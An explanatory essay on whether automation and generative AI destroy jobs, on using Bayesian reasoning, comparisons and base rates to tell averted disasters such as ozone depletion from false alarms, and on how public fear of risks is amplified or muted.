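In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes described "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He considered it temporary. He expected that by 2030 living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher and people would work about 15 hours a week. Incomes in Britain and the United States have already risen that much, but people chose to buy more goods and services rather than cut their hours that far.

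The fear returned with the first computers. In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". It argued that automated production would need less and less human labour, and that the government should therefore guarantee everyone an income. Congress set up a commission on automation that year.

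The commission reported in 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", and blamed high unemployment mainly on weak demand. If output per worker grows by 3 per cent a year and the workforce by 1.5 per cent, total spending has to grow by about 4.5 per cent to keep everyone employed. Slower growth leaves people out of work even without unusual advances in technology. American unemployment fell from 5.2 per cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent in 1969, helped by a tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War. This happened while computers kept spreading and without the guaranteed income, which the government never adopted, so the memorandum was a false alarm about its own time rather than a warning that averted a disaster. The commission acknowledged the harm to individuals and recommended public jobs and help with retraining.

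### Why one study found 47 per cent and another 9

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They asked machine-learning researchers to judge whether computers could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations. They then used a statistical model to find which characteristics, such as a need for originality, persuasion or dexterity, went with a "no", and to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They counted everyone in occupations with a probability above 70 per cent as being at high risk.

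Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in 2016 that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation, but in an international survey only about a quarter of those clerks worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Arntz's team used the survey to estimate a separate probability for each worker, and found that only 9 per cent of jobs had a probability above 70 per cent.

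Suppose an occupation has 100 workers, of whom 40 do routine work with a 95 per cent probability of automation and 60 do more varied work with a 55 per cent probability. The average is 71 per cent, so Frey and Osborne's method counts all 100 workers as being at high risk, while Arntz's counts only the 40 who do routine work. When her team applied both methods to the same American data in 2017, the share at high risk fell from 38 per cent to 9 per cent.

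Arntz's team started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities but used a statistical method that tends to pull individual estimates towards the middle. This leaves fewer above any high cut-off, so the lower number is not simply a correction of the higher one. Both studies estimated what machines could technically do, not how many people would lose their jobs, and American employment has grown since 2013. Frey and Osborne's original judgements also look less reliable now, because they gave developers of application software only about a 4 per cent chance of automation, and programming is now one of the jobs that AI affects most.

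### How employment recovers

Economists usually explain the effect of automation on jobs in three steps, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out formally in the late 2010s:

1. *Displacement.* A machine takes over tasks that people did, so each unit of output needs less labour.
2. *Productivity and demand.* Production becomes cheaper. Customers buy more of the product or spend their savings on other things, and employers need people for the tasks that machines still cannot do.
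3. *New tasks.* People begin doing kinds of work that did not exist before, often because of the new technology.

Rising sales may not be enough to preserve an industry's jobs. Employment in an industry equals its output multiplied by the labour needed for each unit, so if a machine halves the labour per unit, sales must double to keep everyone employed. James Bessen, an American economist, found that nineteenth-century machines eventually removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cotton cloth. Sales had to grow fiftyfold to keep the same number of weavers employed, and they grew by more than that. Food is different because people do not eat twice as much when it gets cheaper. The share of American workers in farming fell from about 40 per cent in 1900 to less than 2 per cent now.

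Their grandchildren mostly found work in new occupations. David Autor and his colleagues estimated that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 did kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940.

### Telephone operators and factory workers

Between 1920 and 1940, the American telephone company AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of its network. *Youth Job Loss to AI is Overblown*, an opinion piece in The Harvard Salient, cites this as a reason for optimism, claiming that most operators learned new skills and returned to work. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied the change city by city and found that the young women who came after the operators were just as likely to have jobs, often as secretaries or in restaurants. The labour market recovered mainly because of these other workers. Ten years later, the operators themselves were more likely than similar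 women to have left work or to be in a lower-paid occupation.

Robots have had similarly uneven effects. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American regions between 1990 and 2007 and found that one more industrial robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. That implied about 400,000 lost jobs nationally, which was serious for some factory towns but small relative to the whole economy. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and his colleagues found that new service jobs made up for the losses in manufacturing. German factories mostly kept their existing workers and hired fewer young people.

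### Young workers since ChatGPT

The latest fear concerns generative AI, software that produces text, images and computer code, which became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Those five years have not passed, but researchers have looked for early signs of job losses.

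The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used ADP payroll records covering several million Americans. It ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could help with or take over. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by 10 per cent in the rest. This left their employment in the exposed occupations about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of job losses across the economy.

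Employers had mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people used AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they used it more as an assistant. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing some workers and helping others.

But exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways. They employ more graduates, and adjusting for that halves the estimated effect. They also boomed during the pandemic, so part of the later fall was a return to normal, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline continued well past that point. ADP's clients are also unusually large firms, and between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was about 13 percentage points in its payroll data but only 2 in a national survey. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

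### The remote-work explanation

Many of the jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work is a more likely reason than AI for the decline in junior hiring. New workers need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, both of which are harder at a distance, so a firm with remote staff may prefer people who already know the job.

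They examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Separately, AI exposure and suitability for remote work each predicted a similar fall in the junior share of hiring by 2025. When they put both into the same model, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect often became too small to distinguish from zero. The timing also supports their case, since junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, as the economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*.

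When Brynjolfsson's team made a similar adjustment, their estimate of the gap between the most and least exposed jobs barely changed, from 18 percentage points to 15. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as receptionist and bank teller, though some of those jobs were already disappearing before 2022. The two teams used different data, and the effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because both affect nearly the same occupations. Remote work fits the start of the decline better than AI does, but it is less clear why remote work would keep widening the gap until mid-2026, unless firms were slow to adjust. Both could be involved. Deming suggests that remote work broke junior jobs into routine digital tasks that AI could then take over.

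### Evidence from the rest of 2026

Unemployment figures from the summer of 2026 do not suggest that AI was shutting American graduates out of work altogether. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July or August. Nor did their unemployment rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees, even when the count included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking or not yet started. The study found some link with remote work.

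This is good evidence against a sudden collapse, but it does not contradict the payroll study. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's figures but is missing from ADP's count of young programmers.

In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, the Danish researchers Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) avoided the problem of measuring exposure to AI by identifying firms that had started using it. By late 2025, employment at firms that had adopted AI in 2023 had fallen 11 per cent further behind its earlier path than employment at other firms had. The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people. These firms had too few workers to affect national employment. However, some firms may have adopted AI because they were already planning to hire less.

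Other European and Canadian results conflict. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Germany's ifo Institute found 14 per cent fewer full-time workers aged 20 to 24 in jobs highly exposed to AI than in 2022. But Eurofound, an EU agency, found that hiring rates across the EU had fallen by similar proportions for young and older workers, and that a growing share of newly hired young people went into occupations that use AI heavily. In Canada, youth hiring fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI than in those where AI might replace people, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

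French job advertisements suggest that AI may be affecting older workers. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) describes an indicator from the credit insurer Coface and a research group. In the third quarter of 2026, the indicator showed that vacancies had grown more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, at every level of experience. If the main cause were poor supervision of junior staff working remotely, jobs requiring more than four years' experience should have been less affected. AI could explain the pattern, but so could a general slump in office work.

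*The employment impact of AI*, an OECD survey of employers in 14 countries published in December, found no widespread job losses from AI but a larger risk to early-career and low-skilled workers. Among employers using AI, 39 per cent had added staff in the past year and 11 per cent had cut them, according to Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*, a Serbian news report. Only 9 per cent of those making cuts called AI the main reason, or about one in a hundred of all the employers using it. The survey could miss some of the decline in hiring, though, because employers may not count a vacancy they never advertised as a cut.

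By the end of 2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment. It is plausible that AI has made it harder for some young people to start a career, but researchers have not established how much of that difficulty is due to AI.

### Does past recovery guarantee another one?

Economies have recovered from every earlier wave of automation, but this does not guarantee that they will do so again. Those recoveries depended on people moving into new tasks, which was possible because each earlier machine could do only a narrow range of things. A power loom could not keep the factory's accounts, and a telephone switch could not type letters.

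That step would fail if machines could learn new tasks as quickly and cheaply as people. AI would still make production cheaper and customers would still buy more, but employers could meet the extra demand with more machines. New industries could appear without employing many people.

Even then, people might still have jobs. If machines were scarce, firms would use them where they were most valuable and leave other work to people. But nobody would pay a person much more than a machine would cost for the same result. If a machine can write a report for $1 and a person can write ten equally good ones a day, that person can earn at most $10 a day from the work. Mass automation could therefore ruin workers through low wages even if jobs remained.

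Horses went through something similar. Railways took over long-distance transport in the nineteenth century, but the number of horses in the United States kept growing because farms and cities needed them for shorter journeys. Those decades of growth did not protect horses when tractors and lorries took over the remaining tasks. The number of horses and mules fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. People differ from horses in important ways. They can vote, own machines and prefer a human nurse or musician, but none of these guarantees a good wage for everyone.

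The speed of change also matters, because machines might master new tasks before workers can learn them. Stijn Broecke, an OECD economist who sees no broad job losses so far, says in Asianet Newsable's *OECD Economist Says AI Is Not Eliminating Jobs on a Global Scale* that rapid adoption is already straining retraining and employment services.

If the third step were failing, experienced workers should start to lose ground even in jobs where AI now assists them, and people leaving occupations exposed to AI should struggle to find comparable work. In American payroll data to June 2026, experienced workers in AI-assisted jobs were still gaining ground.

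## How to tell an averted disaster from one that was never coming

When a predicted disaster fails to happen, the quiet outcome says something about the hazard, but how much depends on what people did beforehand. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the amount:

probability that the hazard is real, after a quiet outcome = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

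Here *p* is someone's estimate before the event of the probability that the hazard is real, *a* is the chance of a quiet outcome if it is real, and *b* is the chance of a quiet outcome if it is not.

Suppose someone thinks a hazard is as likely to be real as imaginary, so p is 0.5. A real hazard has a 90 per cent chance of causing visible harm if nobody treats it. A good response cuts that chance by 95 per cent, to 4.5 per cent. An imaginary hazard never causes harm, so b is 1.

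| What people did | Chance of a quiet outcome if the hazard is real | Belief that it was real, after a quiet outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Acted, and cut the risk by 95% | 95.5% | 49% |
| Acted, but cut the risk by only 20% | 28% | 22% |
| Did nothing, but gained 70% protection from fixes made elsewhere | 73% | 42% |
| Did nothing and had no protection | 10% | 9% |

Where people acted effectively, a quiet outcome barely changes the probability that the danger was real. It proves neither the sceptic's claim that the alarm was a hoax nor the engineer's claim that the work was necessary. The probability of a real danger falls at least slightly in every row of the table, so a quiet outcome alone is never evidence for it.

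When the response to a warning was weak, the absence of disaster is much stronger evidence that the warning was wrong. West Germany's sulphur controls came too late to save trees that were supposed to die by 1986, so the trees' survival counted heavily against the forecast. The table row with fixes made elsewhere resembles Italy's position before Y2K. If ten such places all had no disaster, belief in the warning would fall to about 4 per cent if their outcomes were independent, but they would not be, because all ten would have relied on the same software corrections.

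Other evidence therefore has to show what would have happened without the response.

### Comparing places and doses

The most direct approach is to compare places that acted with places that did not. This works best as a natural experiment, in which the places responded differently for reasons unrelated to the hazard. The places must also have been about equally exposed, and those that acted must not have protected those that did nothing.

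The places at greatest risk usually take the most precautions, which can make a good precaution look useless. If a riverside town has a 40 per cent chance of flooding in a decade, it might build a levee that halves the risk, while a hilltop town with a 5 per cent chance builds nothing. Across many such pairs, the towns with levees will flood four times as often as the towns without. Comparing one place before and after a change avoids this problem, but other things may change at the same time. When South Africa went back to spraying DDT, for example, doctors also began using a better malaria drug.

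If every place took some action, researchers can check whether more exposure brought more harm, or a stronger response brought less. Gull eggs with more pesticide residue had thinner shells, which helped make the case against DDT convincing. Brain tumours did not become more common as mobile phones spread, which is part of the reason the case against phones is weak. This method requires accurate measurements over a wide range of doses. It can miss a hazard that does harm only above some threshold, and it can mislead if people with high exposure also differ in other ways.

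Spending on a response also has diminishing returns. If the first tenth of the spending removes most of the danger, countries that spent half as much as others will do about equally well. That would show that the last half of the spending was wasted, but not whether the first tenth was needed.

### Tests, near misses and recorded forecasts

A stress test deliberately creates the dangerous conditions, and an audit looks for weaknesses before they cause harm. Either can provide evidence about whether a danger is real before anyone knows the outcome, as Anderson's survey of Cambridge University did for Y2K. The sample has to be representative, and the tester should have no stake in the result.

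An audit that finds no faults can still miss many. If an auditor tests 300 randomly chosen devices and finds no faults, the true fault rate is probably below 1 per cent, because at a rate of 1 per cent there would be only a 5 per cent chance of finding none. But in a country with a million such devices, a rate just under 1 per cent means nearly 10,000 faulty ones. Testing devices one at a time also misses faults in the connections between them. On the other hand, counting every fault as a disaster prevented overstates the danger, because many would only have printed a wrong date.

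Precautions are rarely complete, and the gaps show what the hazard does when nobody stops it. The aluminium plant that shut down on the 366th day of 1996 showed on a small scale what unrepaired software could do. Engineers can also use near misses to estimate the risk long before a disaster occurs. Suppose a disaster requires two independent safeguards to fail, and each fails one time in ten. Both will fail one time in a hundred, and exactly one will fail 18 times in a hundred, so engineers should see about 18 near misses for every disaster.

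That calculation fails if one event can disable both safeguards. At Fukushima Daiichi the earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami it caused flooded the backup generators. An estimate based on near misses elsewhere in which a single power source failed would have made such a plant look much safer than it was. People also have to agree on what counts as a near miss, since a loose definition can make any system look constantly close to disaster.

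Forecasts are useful evidence if someone wrote them down in advance with a date, a size and a probability. The written record matters because people remember their own predictions as more accurate than they were. Ulrich's prediction that the first large forests would die within five years was specific enough to be proved wrong, but many warnings are too vague to test. Even with a specific forecast, one outcome is a poor test of a probability. If a year passes without a disaster, a forecaster who gave it a 1 per cent chance and one who gave it 20 per cent can both claim to have been right. Only a long series of forecasts will show whose probabilities were more accurate.

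If people respond to a warning, we cannot use the outcome to test a forecast of what would have happened without the response. Forecasters can partly solve this problem by also predicting earlier signs, such as a rising concentration of some chemical, that should appear before the response has had time to work.

### How chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone

None of the comparisons between places could work for the ozone layer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) mix through the whole atmosphere, so no country that ignored the warning could show what would have happened without a treaty. Scientists had to calculate it instead, which was possible because they understood the chemistry:

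1. CFCs do not dissolve in rain or react with much near the ground. They last for decades and gradually drift up into the stratosphere, the layer that contains most of the world's ozone.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) then meets a free oxygen atom: ClO + O → Cl + O₂. The chlorine atom is now free to attack another ozone molecule.

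One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this in *Nature* in 1974, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans four years later.

The early forecasts were right about the cause but did not predict the worst of the damage. Models predicted a gradual loss of ozone, mostly high in the stratosphere. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing every spring. Thin clouds form there in winter in the very cold stratosphere, and reactions on the cloud particles turn inactive chlorine compounds into forms that spring sunlight breaks up. No model had included those reactions. In 1987 research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and found that ozone fell sharply just where chlorine monoxide rose.

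The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Chlorine would have kept building up in the atmosphere under those terms. Governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and 1992. Industrial countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996, and poorer countries had until 2010.

### The "world avoided"

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (2009), Newman, Oman and colleagues simulated a future in which nobody ever regulated ozone-destroying gases. In their model, changes in chemistry, sunlight and the movement of air affected one another. They assumed that production of the gases would grow by 3 per cent a year, a tenfold increase between 1987 and 2065.

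In the simulation, the world lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. The polar losses lasted all year instead of one season. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years because the air had become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer. Extending a trend line from the 1980s would not have predicted the tropical collapse, which depends on how chemistry and temperature interact.

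Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, added the effect on plants, which absorb less carbon dioxide when ultraviolet radiation damages them. Without the treaty, plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the last two decades of this century. That would have added 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air and warmed the planet by a further 0.5 to 1 °C. By around 2100, simulated plants in a world without the treaty took up only 15 per cent as much carbon as in a world with it, according to an interview with Young in the earth science magazine Eos. Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts the total extra warming at 2.5 °C, much of it because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases.

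Laboratory experiments and atmospheric measurements both support the chemistry behind these results. The effect on plants is much less certain, and most of the twofold range in the carbon estimate comes from different assumptions about how badly ultraviolet radiation stunts growth. There is also little evidence from today's plants about how they would respond to radiation as strong as in the simulation.

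The assumption about human behaviour is the weakest. Young's team also assumed that CFC use would grow by 3 per cent a year, according to *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change*, a summary from UKCEH, the research centre where one of the team worked. People would have had to keep increasing production for decades while sunburn and crop damage steadily worsened. Some governments would surely have acted before 2065. Young hoped that the world would never have reached the catastrophe he simulated, according to remarks that Advanced Science News adapted from a Lancaster University press release. A realistic alternative to the Montreal Protocol is a later treaty, not permanent inaction. The simulations therefore show that the hazard was real and could have become enormous, but they overstate how much harm the Protocol prevented.

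A later treaty might not have worked, however. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the Montreal Protocol to succeed as well as it did. CFCs also last so long that even if production had stopped the day people noticed serious harm, the ozone layer would have needed many decades to recover.

Events since 1987 support the models. Chlorine in the stratosphere peaked in the 1990s and began to fall, and ozone stopped declining at about the same time. A violation of the treaty later tested the models by accident. In 2018 scientists reported that one of the main CFCs had been disappearing from the air more slowly since 2012, which meant somebody was releasing more of it. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. After the authorities there responded, emissions fell and the CFC's concentration began dropping faster again. A 2022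 United Nations assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Of the large alarms of its time, the ozone warning is the clearest case of an averted disaster, although nobody can say exactly how much harm was avoided.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

If investigators could judge many past alarms this way, they could calculate what share were false. The best-known attempt comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons* project. Its first volume (2001) contained 14 histories of hazards such as asbestos and CFCs, all cases of missed warnings. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner looked for such examples themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*,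 written for the second volume (2013).

Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a regulatory false positive, meaning an unnecessary regulation. Most came from a few books, including one from the American Council on Science and Health. They counted a case as a genuine false positive only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the activity did not pose that risk. For this evidence, they relied on international expert panels where they could, then on national bodies, and on individual studies only if neither had reported.

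| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Still undecided | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

The four cases that remained were the 1976 swine flu campaign, warning labels on saccharin, limits on food irradiation and a response to a maize disease. The United States required the saccharin labels from 1977 because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later found that it did so through a process that appears not to matter in people. After some animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young, American regulators stopped approving new uses of irradiation, which kills germs in food, for almost 20 years. A World Health Organization review in 1981 found irradiated food safe.

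The maize case doesn't fit the definition well. After southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, ruined part of the 1970 harvest, the US Department of Agriculture arranged for extra planting in 1971. The blight returned but did less damage, probably because the weather had changed. The hazard was real and only the forecast for 1971 was wrong, much like the forecast that Hurricane Ivan would flood New Orleans.

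Hansen and Tickner concluded that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives" and that fear of them is misplaced. They noted that the irradiation and saccharin mistakes did less harm because people had alternatives, such as better hygiene in food factories.

### What the count leaves out

Hansen was on the editorial team of the volume in which the review appeared, and the project favoured precaution. The volume's preface begins by declaring that there is "something profoundly wrong with the way we are living today", according to the European Environment Agency's summary. Another chapter, the agency's *More or less precaution?*, blames much of the opposition to precaution on "vested interests". These sympathies matter because many of the cases required a judgement call. They do not make the verdicts wrong, and Hansen and Tickner published all 88 so that other researchers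 could check them.

The criteria also favour the conclusion, because they make a false positive much harder to establish than a real risk. A case counts as a false positive only if scientists have strong evidence that something is harmless, which is very hard to obtain. A "real risk" requires only a hazard and some exposure to it, however small the harm. Acid rain qualifies because it damaged high-altitude spruce forests in the eastern United States, although the fears about crops proved unfounded. An alarm that exaggerated the harm a hundredfold could still count as a "real risk". Some of the undecided cases are also surprising. One is mad cow disease, which had already killed well over a hundred people, and another is the danger of Bt maize to monarch butterflies, which the field studies of 2001 had found to be very small.

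Alarms that never led to regulation can still do harm. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Much larger studies found no link, but many British parents had already refused the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner exclude the case because health agencies kept recommending vaccination. That makes sense for a study of regulation, but the scare was a false alarm in the ordinary sense. Other alarms in the same category were well founded, such as the one over the Dalkon Shield, an American contraceptive device that caused serious infections.

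Another problem with comparing false alarms and missed warnings is that nobody has a complete list of either. The *Late Lessons* editors chose most of their cases because people had ignored a warning, so the number of missed warnings in the two volumes doesn't show how common they are. Some missed warnings leave no record. A factory worker may suspect a chemical and tell only a foreman, or a disease may have so many causes that nobody traces it. Forgotten scares disappear from the record too. The first *Late Lessons* volume points out that the costs of prevention are usually immediate and fall on identifiable people, while the costs of inaction are spread out and come later. A company that had to withdraw a product therefore has the motive and the figures to complain, which helps explain why critics could list 88 alleged false alarms.

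A better study would include every warning in a sample chosen before anyone checked the outcomes, such as all the warnings that certain newspapers printed in one decade. Researchers would still have to separate the averted disasters from the false alarms case by case.

### Choosing a reference class

A base rate is the share of cases in a group, called the reference class, that turned out a given way. The 88 cases yield very different base rates depending on which are included in the class and how the undecided ones are handled.

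| How the cases are counted | False positives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 88, with Hansen and Tickner's verdicts | 4 of 88 | 5% |
| Only cases they judged to be real risks or false positives | 4 of 32 | 13% |
| All 88, if half the undecided cases prove false | 20 of 88 | 23% |
| All 88, if every undecided case proves false | 36 of 88 | 41% |

The choice affects what people should conclude when no disaster happens. Someone who counts only the settled cases would start with an 88 per cent probability that a new hazard is real (28 of 32), while someone who counts established risks among all 88 cases would start with 32 per cent. With the other numbers from the first example unchanged, if nobody acts and nothing happens, the first person should still see a 41 per cent chance that the danger was real, and the second only 4 per cent.

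Narrower classes differ even more. On Hansen and Tickner's list, the long-lived pollutants DDT, dioxin, PCBs and mercury all count as real risks. Of the two artificial sweeteners, one is a false positive and the other is undecided. Mobile phones, electric blankets, electromagnetic fields and computer screens are not classed as established risks. A new sweetener that does not break down in rivers would fit both the pollutant and sweetener classes, and the list does not show which comparison is better.

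The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest reference class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible but hard to do for technology alarms, because a class narrow enough to resemble the new case may contain only two or three old ones. It helps to choose several classes before looking at how the cases in them turned out. The choice of class matters little if the conclusion holds in all of them, but if the conclusion reverses, the base rate is too weak to settle the argument.

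Direct evidence about the hazard can also make the base rate almost irrelevant. The ozone layer is on the list of 88 because a 1994 book dismissed its destruction as a false alarm. By then scientists had spent years measuring the hole and the chlorine that caused it, and those measurements were far stronger evidence than any statistic about earlier chemical scares.

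## How fears spread, and what false alarms do to later warnings

How much people worry about a hazard depends only partly on the evidence. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island probably killed nobody, but it devastated the plant's owner, led to stricter regulation and hardened opposition to reactors around the world. The EPA estimates that radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, yet most people rarely think about radon.

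*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed a framework to explain why public concern about a hazard sometimes grows larger than experts' assessment of it (social amplification) and sometimes stays smaller (attenuation).

### From an event to its ripples

The framework follows a fear through five stages:

1. Something happens, such as an accident, a leak or the publication of a worrying study.
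2. People describe it in messages, which the framework calls signals. These carry facts, but also conclusions, values and images, such as a mushroom cloud.
3. Scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends pass the signals on. Each of them leaves some things out, stresses others and may add an interpretation.
4. The people who receive the signals judge them by mental shortcuts and by the values of their own group, then decide whether to act.
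5. Their actions have secondary effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits and new rules. Other people react to these in turn, so the effects spread outwards like ripples in a pond.

In the 1980s, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than a quarter.

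Distrust can also spread from one technology to another. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes British workshops on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Participants distrusted assurances about the new methods because they remembered hearing that fracking was safe.

Secondary effects can increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although Kasperson and colleagues note that these are by far the riskiest stages of operation. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the 11 September 2001 attacks because they drove instead of flying.

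Experiments have reproduced the third stage on a small scale. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information about a topic and asked each to pass a message to the next person in a chain. The messages became more negative as they travelled, especially when the topic was frightening. Showing people the original information again did not remove the bias. The laboratory chains had no editors or experts who might correct a message, but many online conversations don't either.

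### Dread, the unknown and cascades

Some hazards are much easier to amplify than others. In a 1987 article in *Science*, the American psychologist Paul Slovic reported how people had rated 81 hazards on 18 characteristics, such as whether exposure was voluntary. Two dimensions explained most of the variation in the ratings. "Dread" hazards seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair. "Unknown" hazards are new or invisible, and their harm may be delayed. Nuclear power scored high on both. Asked to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, American students put nuclear power first and experts put it twentieth.

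Slovic found that the more dread a hazard inspired, the more people wanted it strictly regulated. Experts' rankings followed expected deaths more closely. But the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that Slovic's strong correlations came from averaging people's ratings, and that dimensions such as dread explained only about a fifth of the differences between individuals.

Unfamiliar hazards also alarm people because an accident may be a sign of worse to come. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider concern because people understand trains, but a small accident at a reactor or genetics laboratory can suggest that the people in charge do not understand what they are doing.

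In a 1999 article, the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, the critic of the precautionary principle, described how such beliefs snowball in an "availability cascade". Repetition makes a danger easier to recall, and so makes it seem more likely. Some people adopt the belief because they assume that others know something. Others hide their doubts to avoid seeming callous or ignorant. Activists, companies and politicians may try to start a cascade.

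A cascade can mislead people even if each reasons sensibly. Suppose a harmless chemical seems equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each person has private evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time. They announce their conclusions one after another. There is a 9 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two people will both wrongly call it dangerous. The third person may have evidence that it is safe, but will reasonably give more weight to two opinions than to one. Everyone afterwards is in the same position, so the group stops learning from new evidence. If the first two disagree, the next pair can also start a cascade, which brings the total chance of a false alarm to about 16 per cent. If 100 people voted without hearing one another's conclusions, the majority would almost never be wrong.

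By the same arithmetic, people have a 16 per cent chance of being falsely reassured about a dangerous chemical. So a cascade is not evidence that a fear is unfounded. Kuran and Sunstein's leading example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to an old chemical dump. They thought the evidence of illness was too weak to justify the national alarm, but the chemicals had leaked.

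### Why some hazards attract too little concern

Attenuation is often useful, because nobody could function while worrying about every risk. It becomes dangerous when people ignore a hazard they could easily reduce. Kasperson and colleagues cite radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt and aflatoxin in peanut butter as examples.

These hazards are familiar or inspire little dread, and they kill people one at a time in different places. Daily experience also misleads people, because a driver who leaves the seat belt off nearly always arrives safely, and each trip seems to confirm that the belt is unnecessary. Radon has no smell and comes from the ground, so there is nobody to blame and no company to campaign against. Homeowners may also avoid testing for it if a bad result would make the house harder to sell.

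Profit can keep concern low as well. Tobacco companies spent decades disputing the evidence that smoking causes cancer. Public argument among experts tends to increase fear of a hazard that people already dread, but it can give users of a familiar product a reason to keep using it. In the United States, the public response to opioid painkillers was muted before 2011 even though warning signs were growing. A study of that crisis, which Kasperson and colleagues summarise in their 2022 review, found that the framework included too little about economic incentives.

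Experts can contribute to a risk drawing less attention before any journalist is involved. In 1984 the EPA was examining ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain. It concentrated on contaminated food and water because people were anxious about them. The agency knew that leaded petrol also released the chemical into the air and was a significant source of exposure, but the public heard only about the cancer risks from food and water.

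### Amplified compared with what?

The word "amplified" seems to imply that a risk has a correct size, which experts know and the public distorts. The anthropologist Steve Rayner made this objection, and a critic writing for the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, asks whether the framework describes louder coverage or a greater risk. The original article is ambiguous, because it denies that a "true" risk exists but sets out to explain strong reactions to risks that experts consider minor.

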